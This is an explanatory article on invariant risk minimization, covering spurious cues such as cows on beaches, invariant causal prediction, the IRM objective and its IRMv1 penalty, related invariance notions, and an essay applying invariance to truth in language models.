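# Invariant Risk Minimization: Learning Causal Features from Several Training Environments

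## Why ordinary training picks up unreliable cues

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training machine learning models on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, cameras or countries. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to find properties of the input that have the same relation to the correct answer in every source. They hoped that these properties would be the causes of the answer, and that a model built on them would keep working in conditions absent from its training data. A similar problem in AI safety is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

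In supervised learning, a model receives inputs with their correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. A cue is any property of the input that helps predict the label. Training favours whatever cues lower the loss, whether or not they will remain correlated with the label later.

### Cows on beaches

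Arjovsky and colleagues begin with a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network reaches a low training error by labeling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

The camel example is hypothetical, but real image classifiers have had trouble with cows on beaches. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a beach scene with cows, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal. The researchers then measured the effect using camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, so the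 background at each location hardly changes. Their classifier mislabelled 19.06% of test images from the ten locations that supplied its training data and 41.04% of images from nine new locations. Cropping the images to the animals reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so background is probably not the whole explanation.

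Suppose the cow photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in the first and 90% in the second. A cow's shape predicts the label "cow" equally well in both countries, so it is an invariant cue. Grass is a varying cue because its relation to the label differs between the countries. Many papers call such cues spurious. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses Ireland and India as the two countries, because many Indian cows stand in city streets.

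A network may rely on grass even though it is a weaker cue than shape in the training data, where some cows stand elsewhere and shape never fails. Arjovsky (2021) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, that ordinary training would settle on shape if it had unlimited photographs. But real networks have limited data and often more parameters than examples, so many parameter settings fit the training set perfectly. The usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, tends towards the simpler of these; for linear models, it finds the one with the smallest weights. Green texture is simpler to detect than an animal's outline. Arjovsky suggests that this preference for simpler solutions is probably the main reason large models pick up varying cues, but he does not test it.

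### Environments, risk and interventions

An environment is a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The risk $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data from all training environments and looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pool.

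Arjovsky and colleagues want something else, a predictor with a low out-of-distribution risk:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment that could occur, including those nobody has observed. *Invariant Risk Minimization* mentions a world with the Sun switched off as an example.

Arjovsky's thesis describes some drawbacks of a worst-case criterion. The noisiest environment can dominate the maximum, so the criterion can't distinguish two predictors that do equally badly there but differ everywhere else. Averaging over environments instead requires a probability for each one, which is hard to specify and harder to compute with. According to the thesis, ERM is essentially the best available method when future environments are drawn from the same distribution as the training environments, only average performance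 matters, and nothing else is known about the data. IRM is for cases where new environments may lie well outside the range of the old ones, but all of them share some structure that a learner could exploit.

A structural equation model describes that structure with a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. Running the equations in causal order produces a sample of data. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, which creates a new environment. Interventions have to be restricted, because arbitrary changes to the equation for $Y$ would make prediction impossible. Arjovsky and colleagues allow an intervention if it creates no causal loop, leaves the average of $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the variance of $Y$ around that average within a finite range.

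### A worked example

The paper's first example has three variables:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

The noise terms $N_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent of one another and normally distributed around zero. The first two share a variance $\sigma^2$, which depends on the environment, and $N_2$ has a variance of 1. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. One could think of an exposure, an illness and a symptom. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. There are two training environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the other with $\sigma^2 = 20$. A least-squares regression within each environment gives these results:

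| Inputs used | Weights at $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Weights at $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Mean squared error in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ alone | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ alone gives a weight equal to the covariance of $X_2$ and $Y$, which is $2\sigma^2$, divided by the variance of $X_2$, which is $2\sigma^2 + 1$. When the regression uses both inputs, $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $X_2$ differs from it by noise of variance 1. Least squares weights the inputs in inverse proportion to those variances, which gives $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$.

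Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments, but its training error is ten to twenty times that of the others. Unlike in the cow example, more data would not help here, because the cue whose coefficient varies predicts better in both training environments.

The trouble with $X_2$ appears under intervention. Take any linear predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ and an environment in which someone holds $X_2$ fixed at a value $c$. $X_2$ then carries no information about $Y$, and the expected squared error is

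$$(1-a)^2\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + b^2c^2.$$

If $b$ is anything other than zero, the last term grows without limit as $c$ grows. The paper's own illustration sets $X_2$ to one million. With the weight of 10/11 from the first environment, the squared error is then about 830 billion. The same reasoning fixes the weight on $X_1$: with $b = 0$, holding $X_1$ at an extreme value produces an unbounded error unless $a = 1$. So $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is the only linear predictor with a finite out-of-distribution risk, and its risk equals the largest noise variance that $Y$ can have. (A nonlinear predictor could use a bounded function of $X_2$ and keep its risk finite, but it would still do worse than $X_1$ alone in the worst case.)

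An example that relies on an extreme constant may seem unconvincing. In a variant from Arjovsky's thesis, the relationship between the varying cue and $Y$ reverses instead. All the noise variances are 1, and $X_2$ equals $\beta Y$ plus noise, where $\beta$ is 10 and 20 in the training environments and could be −200 later. A regression on both inputs at $\beta = 10$ gives $X_2$ a weight of 10/101. At $\beta = -200$, that term contributes about −19.8 times $Y$, so the prediction has the wrong sign and is about 20 times too large.

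### Pooling, worst-case training and matching

In the original example, ERM on the pooled data behaves as if there were a single environment with the average noise variance, 15. It gives $X_1$ a weight of 1/16 and $X_2$ 15/16. These weights minimize risk on the pooled data, but their out-of-distribution risk is infinite.

A more cautious approach minimizes the loss in the worst training environment. This is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) describes as minimizing the worst-case risk over a class of plausible test distributions. Group DRO builds that class from predefined groups in the data. Arjovsky and colleagues write the objective as the maximum over training environments of $R^e(f) - r_e$, where each $r_e$ is a constant baseline that can stop a noisy environment from dominating.

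Their Proposition 2 shows that this amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments. The proof is short. Minimizing a maximum is the same as minimizing a number $M$ subject to $R^e(f) - r_e \le M$ for every training environment. Under standard regularity conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of constrained optimization), the solution comes with a non-negative multiplier $\lambda_e$ for each constraint, and at the solution $f^*$ the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to $f$ is zero. $M$ and the baselines do not depend on $f$, so they drop out and leave

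$$\nabla_f \sum_{e} \lambda_e R^e(f) \Big|_{f = f^*} = 0.$$

The robust solution is therefore a stationary point of a weighted sum of the training losses. The baselines affect only the weights.

In the example, any such weighting acts like a single environment with a noise variance $s$ from 10 to 20, and the weight on $X_2$ is $s/(s+1)$. With all baselines at zero, the noisier environment is always the worst, so $s = 20$ and the weight is 20/21. With the variance of $Y$ as the baseline, as in some earlier literature, the quieter environment determines the solution and the weight is 10/11. No choice of baselines brings the weight below 10/11, let alone to zero.

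According to *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), group DRO interpolates among the changes present in the source data, whereas invariant learning tries to extrapolate from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes worst-case training, such as group DRO, as a natural choice when deployment may change the proportions of subpopulations that the training data already contain. It would work for cows on beaches if the training data included enough of these photos and labelled them as a group. It cannot protect a group that is missing from the training data, and if the groups are too coarse, it can hide failures inside one of them.

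Distribution matching comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a model from a labelled source environment to an unlabelled target environment. The learner looks for a representation, a function that turns the raw input into features, that gives the features the same distribution in every environment. It then trains a classifier on those features. In the worked example, this requirement rules out $X_1$, the right feature, because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. It also rules out every other linear feature, because the variance of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is $[(a+b)^2 + b^2]\sigma^2 + b^2$, which can be equal at both values of $\sigma^2$ only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero. Some nonlinear features pass, such as the sign of $X_1$, which is positive half the time in both environments. But the average of $Y$ when $X_1$ is positive is about 2.5 in the first environment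 and 3.6 in the second, so this feature's relation to the label is unstable. A predictor needs that relation to be stable, even if the feature's distribution changes.

Matching features also fails when only the label frequencies change. In an appendix, Arjovsky and colleagues consider a source environment where half the labels are positive and a target where 90% are. Matched features force the classifier to predict "positive" equally often in both. They conclude that its accuracy on the target is at most 20%. This looks like a slip, because a classifier that is perfect on the source would call half of the target positive, and could be right about all of those cases and about the 10% that are negative, for an accuracy of 60%. Their argument still holds with the corrected figure. The label frequencies differ by 40 percentage points while the prediction frequencies are equal, so the error rates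 in the two environments must add up to at least 40%, even when a classifier trained on the source alone would transfer well. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound of this kind for any method that matches features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) shows that, when label frequencies differ, aligning the features better makes the joint error worse.

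Matching the features separately within each label, cows with cows and camels with camels, removes the problem with label frequencies but is still too strict. If one country's herds contain more calves, the distribution of shapes among its cows differs, and matching would discard shape even though it identifies a cow equally well in both places. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a version of this for discrete inputs with noisy labels. When the input frequencies change between environments, matching within labels almost surely rules out every informative representation that supports an invariant rule, including the raw input.

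### What shuffling removes

Singling out $X_1$ requires comparing environments, but people who build datasets commonly discard the information needed to do this. Most learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so they mix data from different sources to make the assumption true.

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is a well-documented case. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recount that the American standards institute NIST first released a training set written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a test set written by 500 high school students. The students' digits were harder to classify. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) reports that an early evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organizations found a significant performance gap between the two sets. The creators of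 MNIST wanted training and test sets with similar distributions, so they put half of the students in each set and filled the rest with employees' digits. This made the benchmark fairer but hid which features of a digit hold across both groups. To trace each digit back to its writer, Yadav and Bottou had to reconstruct the lost image processing pixel by pixel.

In the worked example, pooling the data hides the evidence that $X_2$ is unreliable. When the environments are kept separate, the coefficient on $X_2$ alone is 20/21 in one and 40/41 in the other, a small difference that takes on the order of a thousand examples from each environment to detect with any confidence. In the pooled data, the coefficient is 30/31. If the pooled data are shuffled and split into two random halves, each half gives 30/31 again, and the regression on both inputs gives 1/16 and 15/16 in each, apart from sampling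 error. $X_2$ therefore looks as stable as $X_1$ across the two halves.

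## Invariant predictors and their relation to causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP), a method for finding causes that looks for sets of input variables whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. IRM, introduced four years later, takes its central idea from ICP and is designed to remove two of ICP's limitations.

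### Invariant causal prediction

ICP assumes that the inputs include a set of variables $S^*$ which satisfies the same linear equation in every environment $e$:

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

The coefficients $\gamma^*$ are zero for every variable outside $S^*$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the variables in $S^*$ and has the same distribution in every environment, while the inputs can have any distribution. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this assumption in a linear structural equation model, as long as nobody intervenes on $Y$. Interventions on other variables do not change the equation for $Y$. A set that omits a direct cause, or replaces it with an indirect one, may not satisfy the assumption.

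The method tests every subset $S$ of the inputs. In its faster version, it regresses $Y$ on $S$ in the pooled data and computes the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. It then compares the residuals in each environment with those in all the others, using a t-test for the mean and an F-test for the variance, and rejects $S$ if either differs by more than chance would explain. It returns the variables that belong to every set it did not reject.

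If each test has an error rate of at most $\alpha$, the output contains only members of $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is because the test rejects $S^*$ by mistake with probability at most $\alpha$, and if $S^*$ passes, it is one of the sets in the intersection, so nothing outside it can be in the output. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables an intervention changed. But ICP can miss direct causes. With only one environment, even the empty set passes, so the output is empty. Identifying every direct cause requires enough interventions, for example a separate one on each variable other than $Y$.

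Peters and colleagues compared ICP with other methods in 100 simulated settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. ICP's false selection rate stayed at or below the intended 5%, while every other method had rates of 40% or more in some settings. ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 settings, and a method that exploits non-normal noise was best in 54.

ICP's first limitation is that it requires the noise in $Y$ to have the same distribution in every environment. In the worked example with the exposure $X_1$, the illness $Y$ and the symptom $X_2$, the noise variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The residuals from $X_1$ therefore have different variances, and ICP rejects the true cause. With unlimited data, it would reject every other set too and return nothing. With 1,000 examples from each environment, it would usually do worse and identify the symptom as a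 cause of the illness. The residuals from $X_2$ have variances of 0.96 and 0.98, and those from both inputs have variances of 0.92 and 0.96. An F-test would rarely detect such small differences, so ICP would keep both of these sets and reject $X_1$ alone and the empty set. ICP's guarantee doesn't cover this case because the changing noise violates its assumption.

The other limitation is that ICP is poorly suited to images. It chooses from a list of variables, which for an image are the pixels, and no fixed set of pixels contains the shape of a cow, because the cow can stand anywhere in the frame. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causal relations hold between the things a camera records, not between pixels. Searching every subset of pixels would also be infeasible, since an image of 28 by 28 pixels has about $10^{236}$ subsets. Even with 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues had to shorten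 the search by selecting ten candidate causes for each gene and testing only sets of up to three.

### The definition

Instead of choosing variables, IRM learns a representation $\Phi$, which can be any function of the raw input. A classifier $w$ then predicts the label from $\Phi(X)$. The combination $w \circ \Phi$ is an invariant predictor over a set of environments if the same $w$ is optimal in all of them:

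$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every } e.$$

For common losses, this is a condition on the average label. Consider all the inputs in environment $e$ for which the representation has the value $h$. With squared loss, the expected error of the answer $w(h)$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y^e \mid \Phi = h) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi = h] - w(h)\big)^2.$$

The classifier can change only the second term, which is zero when $w(h)$ equals the expected label. With cross-entropy loss and a binary label, let $p$ be the proportion of positive labels among these inputs. A predicted probability $q$ has an expected loss of $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = p$, and $p$ is again the expected label. One classifier can therefore be optimal in environments $e$ and $e'$ exactly when

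$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every $h$ that occurs in both.

This definition solves ICP's problem with noise. In the worked example, the expected value of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both environments, whatever the noise variance. But the equivalence assumes that $w$ can be any function of $h$. Arjovsky and colleagues give a counterexample in which $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is normally distributed around zero, with a variance that differs between environments. $X$ determines $Y$ completely, yet the only invariant predictor of the form $aX$ has $a = 0$.

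The definition also has a loophole, because it compares only values of $h$ that occur in more than one environment. If every photograph carried a stamp naming its country, a representation that kept the stamp would never take the same value in two countries, so it would count as invariant even if it also kept the grass.

### The argument for direct causes

Arjovsky and colleagues claim that a predictor is invariant over all valid interventions exactly when it uses only the direct causes of $Y$, and exactly when it has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk. They write that "one can show" this and give no proof. The argument needs four premises:

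1. The same structural equation model, changed only by interventions, generates the data in every environment.
2. Every intervention is valid, meaning that it meets the three conditions given earlier. The average of $Y$ given its direct causes therefore stays the same, and the variance around that average has a maximum, $\sigma^2_{\max}$.
3. The set of possible environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, contains every valid intervention, including those that fix all the inputs at once.
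4. The learner can recover the direct causes from the input.

Let $m(p)$ be the average of $Y$ when its direct causes have the values $p$. By the second premise, $m$ is the same function in every environment, so a representation that extracts the direct causes gives an invariant predictor. Its expected squared error is at most $\sigma^2_{\max}$.

Now take any other predictor $v$. Hold the direct causes at $p$ and the other inputs at $z$, and set the noise to its maximum. The prediction is then the constant $v(p,z)$, and its expected squared error is

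$$\sigma^2_{\max} + \big(v(p,z) - m(p)\big)^2.$$

If $v$ differs from $m$ on any input, it does worse than $m$ in some environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski summarize the theory behind ICP similarly in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They write that predicting from the direct causes alone is the best worst-case strategy, and that any predictor that uses another variable fails under some intervention.

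This settles the part about risk. For invariance, the interventions must leave some values of $h$ in common. For example, if an intervention replaces $X_2$ with independent noise, the expected value of $Y$ given $X_2 = h$ is zero. It was $20h/21$ in the first training environment, so $X_2$ is not invariant. A predictor that uses only some of the causes is not invariant either. Suppose $Y = X_1 + X_3 + N_Y$ and the predictor uses only $X_1$. If one intervention sets $X_3$ to $X_1$ and another sets it to $-X_1$, the expected value of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $2X_1$ after the first and zero after the second.

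The second premise already contains much of the conclusion, because it makes the direct causes invariant by definition. The claim that nothing else is invariant depends on the third premise, but no training set contains every valid intervention. With only a few environments, other predictors can also be invariant across all of them, and how many environments are needed to rule those predictors out is a separate question.

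### Three hard cases

A representation that maps every input to zero is invariant whenever the average label is the same in all the training environments. In the worked example, that average is zero in both. An intervention that holds $X_1$ at 5 would move the average of $Y$ to 5, and the representation would no longer be invariant, but the training data contain no such intervention. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that such invariance has little predictive value. IRM avoids this representation by choosing the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss. ICP names no causes if the empty set passes its invariance test.

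An effect of the label can also be invariant. Suppose 10% of patients at each of two hospitals have an illness, and a symptom appears in 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. Two-thirds of patients with the symptom are ill at either hospital, so the symptom is an invariant cue even though it does not cause the illness. If the symptom's biology is the same at a third hospital where 30% of patients are ill, 89% of those with the symptom there are ill. A noisy effect is therefore invariant only if both its mechanism and the label's frequency are stable. In the worked example, the equation for $X_2$ is the same in every training environment, and the relation of $X_2$ to $Y$ varies only because the spread of $Y$ does. If the symptom's mechanism and the illness's frequency are stable wherever doctors will use the model, discarding the symptom only reduces accuracy.

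Conversely, a true cause can look like a varying cue if the label's mechanism changes. Suppose that exposure to a virus makes 40% of people ill in one town and 10% in another, where most people are vaccinated. Exposure causes illness in both towns, but a learner that keeps only invariant predictors would drop it. This case violates the second premise, because the average label given exposure differs between the towns. If the data included vaccination, exposure and vaccination together might have a stable relation to illness. When the missing variable can't be added, Peters and colleagues suggest a weaker test. If the researcher believes that the mechanism of $Y$ changed in at most $V$ environments, ICP can accept a set of variables that passes after some $V$ environments are removed.

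### Whether pixels cause labels

In the worked example it is clear which input is the cause and which is the effect, but researchers disagree about whether images cause their labels (a causal task) or labels cause the images (an anticausal task). Arjovsky and colleagues present both views in a dialogue between two fictional students, Irma and Eric. Irma recalls a lecture by the machine learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf, who considers the recognition of handwritten digits anticausal because a writer thinks of a digit and then produces the pixels. In anticausal tasks, the distribution of labels given inputs often varies between environments. Eric replies that most image labels are human annotations. An annotator looks at the pixels and then chooses a label, so the pixels cause the label. This relation is stable if annotators everywhere follow nearly the same rules.

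Schölkopf and Eric are talking about different variables, the digit the writer meant and the digit the annotator read. Which of the two the label records depends on how the dataset was made. Irma mentions X-rays labelled by biopsy, where the tumour causes the image. The direction can differ even for the same text. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of product reviews. Predicting how many readers will find a review helpful is causal, because they vote after reading it. Predicting the reviewer's own score is anticausal, because the reviewer writes the text to explain the score.

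If Eric is right about annotated photographs, the whole image already gives an invariant predictor, and IRM's constraint doesn't stop that predictor from using the grass. Irma and Eric conclude that ordinary training has a good chance of working on annotation tasks. They expect invariance to help mainly with anticausal tasks, and perhaps when data are scarce. This is awkward for the paper's opening example, since labelling cows and camels is an annotation task.

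If the pixels are all effects of the label, as in Schölkopf's view, they contain none of its direct causes, so a predictor that used only direct causes would have no pixels to use. Veitch and colleagues obtain guarantees for some anticausal tasks but note that the framework of Arjovsky and colleagues rules out this setting.

### Other kinds of invariance

Researchers also use the word "invariance" for several other conditions. The table applies four of them to the worked example.

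| What must be the same in every environment | Formula | Does $X_1$, the cause, pass? | Does $X_2$, the effect, pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distribution | $P(\Phi(X))$ | No | No |
| Feature distribution given the label | $P(\Phi(X) \mid Y)$ | No | Yes |
| Full label distribution given the features | $P(Y \mid \Phi(X))$ | No | No |
| Expected label given the features (IRM) | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$ | Yes | No |

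Matching feature distributions within each label across environments accepts $X_2$ and rejects $X_1$, the opposite of IRM. For a given $Y$, $X_2$ is always $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, while $X_1$ has a mean of $Y/2$ but a variance of 5 in one environment and 10 in the other. ICP fails because it requires the full distribution of the label given the features to be the same in every environment, and the noise changes. For a binary label, ICP's requirement is the same as IRM's, because the expected label determines the whole distribution.

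Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, ask which condition suits which problem. They consider hidden factors, such as the lighting in a clinic, that affect the input but do not cause the label. A hidden common cause links these factors to the label, and only the distribution of that common cause changes between environments. Wang and Veitch prove that such environments must have one of three types of causal structure, each with something different that stays the same:

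- Anticausal: a disease damages blood vessels in the retina, and a nurse photographs them. The distribution of the damage given the disease is stable.
- Confounded outcome: a model predicts whether readers will find a review helpful, and the mood of reviewers and readers varies between types of product. The distribution of the text features that mood does not affect is stable.
- Confounded descendant: a model predicts a disease from medical tests that reflect both its causes and its effects. The label distribution given the unaffected features is stable, and these features are exactly the direct causes.

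ICP and IRM aim to predict from direct causes, which fits only the confounded-descendant structure.

Veitch and colleagues define counterfactual invariance by comparing two versions of a single example. Let $Z$ be a factor that should not affect the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$. For example, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not affect a prediction of how helpful a review is. This kind of invariance needs only one environment, but it requires measuring $Z$.

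Because nobody observes both versions of a natural example, Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that are testable in ordinary data. In an anticausal task, the prediction must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. In a causal task where a hidden common cause links $Z$ to the label, the prediction must be independent of $Z$ overall. Each condition is necessary but not sufficient.

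They tested penalties based on these conditions with the language model BERT. In an anticausal task with Amazon reviews, they altered the words "the" and "a" to create an artificial varying cue. With the penalty meant for anticausal tasks, changing the cue reversed only 1.4% of the predicted labels. With the other penalty, it reversed 2.8% at best, and accuracy fell. In another anticausal task, where they swapped positive and negative adjectives, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap. So to choose the right penalty, a researcher must already know something about the causes that IRM was supposed to discover from the data.

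### Invariance as a mark of truth

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), an essay by one of the inventors of IRM, applies the idea of invariance to statements. It concerns large language models, which learn by maximizing the likelihood of their training text. Lopez-Paz argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Unlikely things, such as lottery wins and rare diseases, happen every day. And if the claim that Berlin is the capital of France appeared often enough in the training text, a model that had learned the text well would repeat it. A person would reject the claim because newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers all contradict it.

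Lopez-Paz takes his alternative from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that an objective fact is one that stays the same under all admissible transformations. In special relativity, for instance, the length of an object depends on the observer's motion, but the space-time interval between two events does not. Lopez-Paz treats each training environment as the result of such a transformation. He writes the invariance condition as $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$, where $E$ is the environment. This means that once the features $\Phi(X)$ are known, the environment gives no further information about the label $Y$.

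He concedes that there is little evidence that IRM works better than ordinary training. One reason, he thinks, is that a label gives away very little about how a classifier reached it, whereas a language model can write out its reasoning. He proposes the following procedure:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer to a question.
2. Have it answer the question from each perspective, with its reasoning.
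3. Ask it what is invariant across the answers, and have it abstain if they share nothing.
4. Optionally, train the model on the resulting answer.

For a list of symptoms, the perspectives might come from a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. Lopez-Paz sketches this idea without experiments.

All three hard cases have counterparts in this procedure. The empty representation corresponds to an answer such as "several conditions could explain these symptoms", which every specialist would accept. IRM rejects useless predictors because their training loss is high, but this procedure has no equivalent of that loss. Lopez-Paz warns that using too many perspectives could leave an empty answer, but he gives no rule for how many to use.

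A stable effect of the label corresponds to an error that runs through the whole training corpus. All the simulated specialists would repeat it, because they are the same model. Lopez-Paz accepts this and recommends also consulting other models, retrieved documents and experiments. Agreement among these sources is stronger evidence the more independent they are. If three sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together 0.1% of the time, but this rises to 10% if two of them copy the third. Agreement is good evidence when it would be improbable if the claim were false, so the essay's argument is against the likelihood of text under a single distribution, not probability in general.

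The proposal's most damaging case is a cause that looks variable. If only the haematologist recognizes a rare blood disease, the correct diagnosis appears in one answer out of three and the procedure discards it, even though rare diseases were among the improbable truths that Lopez-Paz criticized likelihood for missing. He suggests that the model could examine where the specialists' reasoning diverges. This might recover the diagnosis if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answers, but the model would then be judging the quality of the arguments instead of looking for what they share.

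Nozick thought that nobody can know the admissible transformations in advance, and that scientists revise them along with their view of the facts. Likewise, a model would already need a good deal of information about the diagnosis to treat only the haematologist's perspective as admissible for a blood disease.

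## The training objective and its practical version

Arjovsky and colleagues combine invariance and accuracy in one optimization problem. Among all pairs of a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that are invariant across the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$, the learner looks for the pair with the lowest total loss:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ such that } \ R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

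This is the exact IRM problem. In the worked example with the exposure $X_1$, the illness $Y$ and the symptom $X_2$, only two linear predictors meet the constraint. One is $\hat{Y} = X_1$, whose loss in each environment is the noise variance $\sigma^2$, for a total of 10 + 20 = 30. The other always predicts zero and has a total loss of 20 + 40 = 60. The IRM solution is therefore the first predictor, which uses only the cause.

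The problem is much harder for a neural network because each constraint contains its own optimization problem. To check a single representation, the learner has to find the best classifiers for it in every environment and see whether any classifier is best in all of them. Changing the representation changes all of those classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the problem "highly non-convex and difficult to solve", where non-convex means that a search by small improvements can get stuck far from the best solution. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive an approximation, IRMv1, that can be optimized with ordinary gradient descent.

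### From a constraint to a penalty

The derivation starts by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \, D(w, \Phi, e) \Big]$$

$D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the training loss. Gradient descent needs a $D$ that changes smoothly with $\Phi$ and $w$.

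Suppose that the classifier is linear and the loss is squared error. Least squares then gives the best classifier for each environment in closed form:

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big]$$

Arjovsky and colleagues show that the squared distance between $w$ and $w^e_\Phi$, an obvious choice for $D$, fails even in the worked example. They use a representation with two features, $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and the classifier $w = (1, 0)$, which uses only the first. Because $c$ controls how much of the symptom $X_2$ the representation includes, the penalty should decrease as $c$ approaches zero. But when $c$ is small, least squares compensates with a large weight on the second feature. In the first environment that weight is $10/(11c)$, so both the weight and the distance grow without limit as $c$ shrinks. At exactly $c = 0$, the second feature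 is always zero, the classifier $(1, 0)$ is optimal, and the distance drops to zero.

The alternative is to avoid the matrix inversion. A least-squares classifier is optimal when it satisfies the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, so $D$ can measure how badly $w$ violates them:

$$D_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big] \big\|^2$$

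In the example this comes to $c^2\sigma^4$, or $100c^2$ in the first environment. The table compares the two penalties there.

| $c$ | Squared distance between classifiers | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent on the distance would increase $c$ from any starting point except zero, and so let more of the symptom through, whereas gradient descent on the violation of the normal equations leads to $c = 0$. For large $c$, the distance penalty levels off at about 0.83 because the weight on $X_1$ is still wrong, although the paper describes it as approaching zero.

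### A single number as the classifier

The new penalty can be reduced without making the predictor any more invariant. Halving every feature and doubling every weight in the classifier leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts $D_{\text{lin}}$ to a quarter of its value, and repeating this makes the penalty arbitrarily small. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing the classifier in advance and training only the representation. In principle, this doesn't limit which predictors can be learned, because a flexible representation can absorb any invertible change to its features.

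They then show that the fixed classifier can be the number 1. Their Theorem 4 concerns linear predictors with a weight vector $v$ and convex, differentiable losses. It states that $v$ can be split into a linear representation and a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

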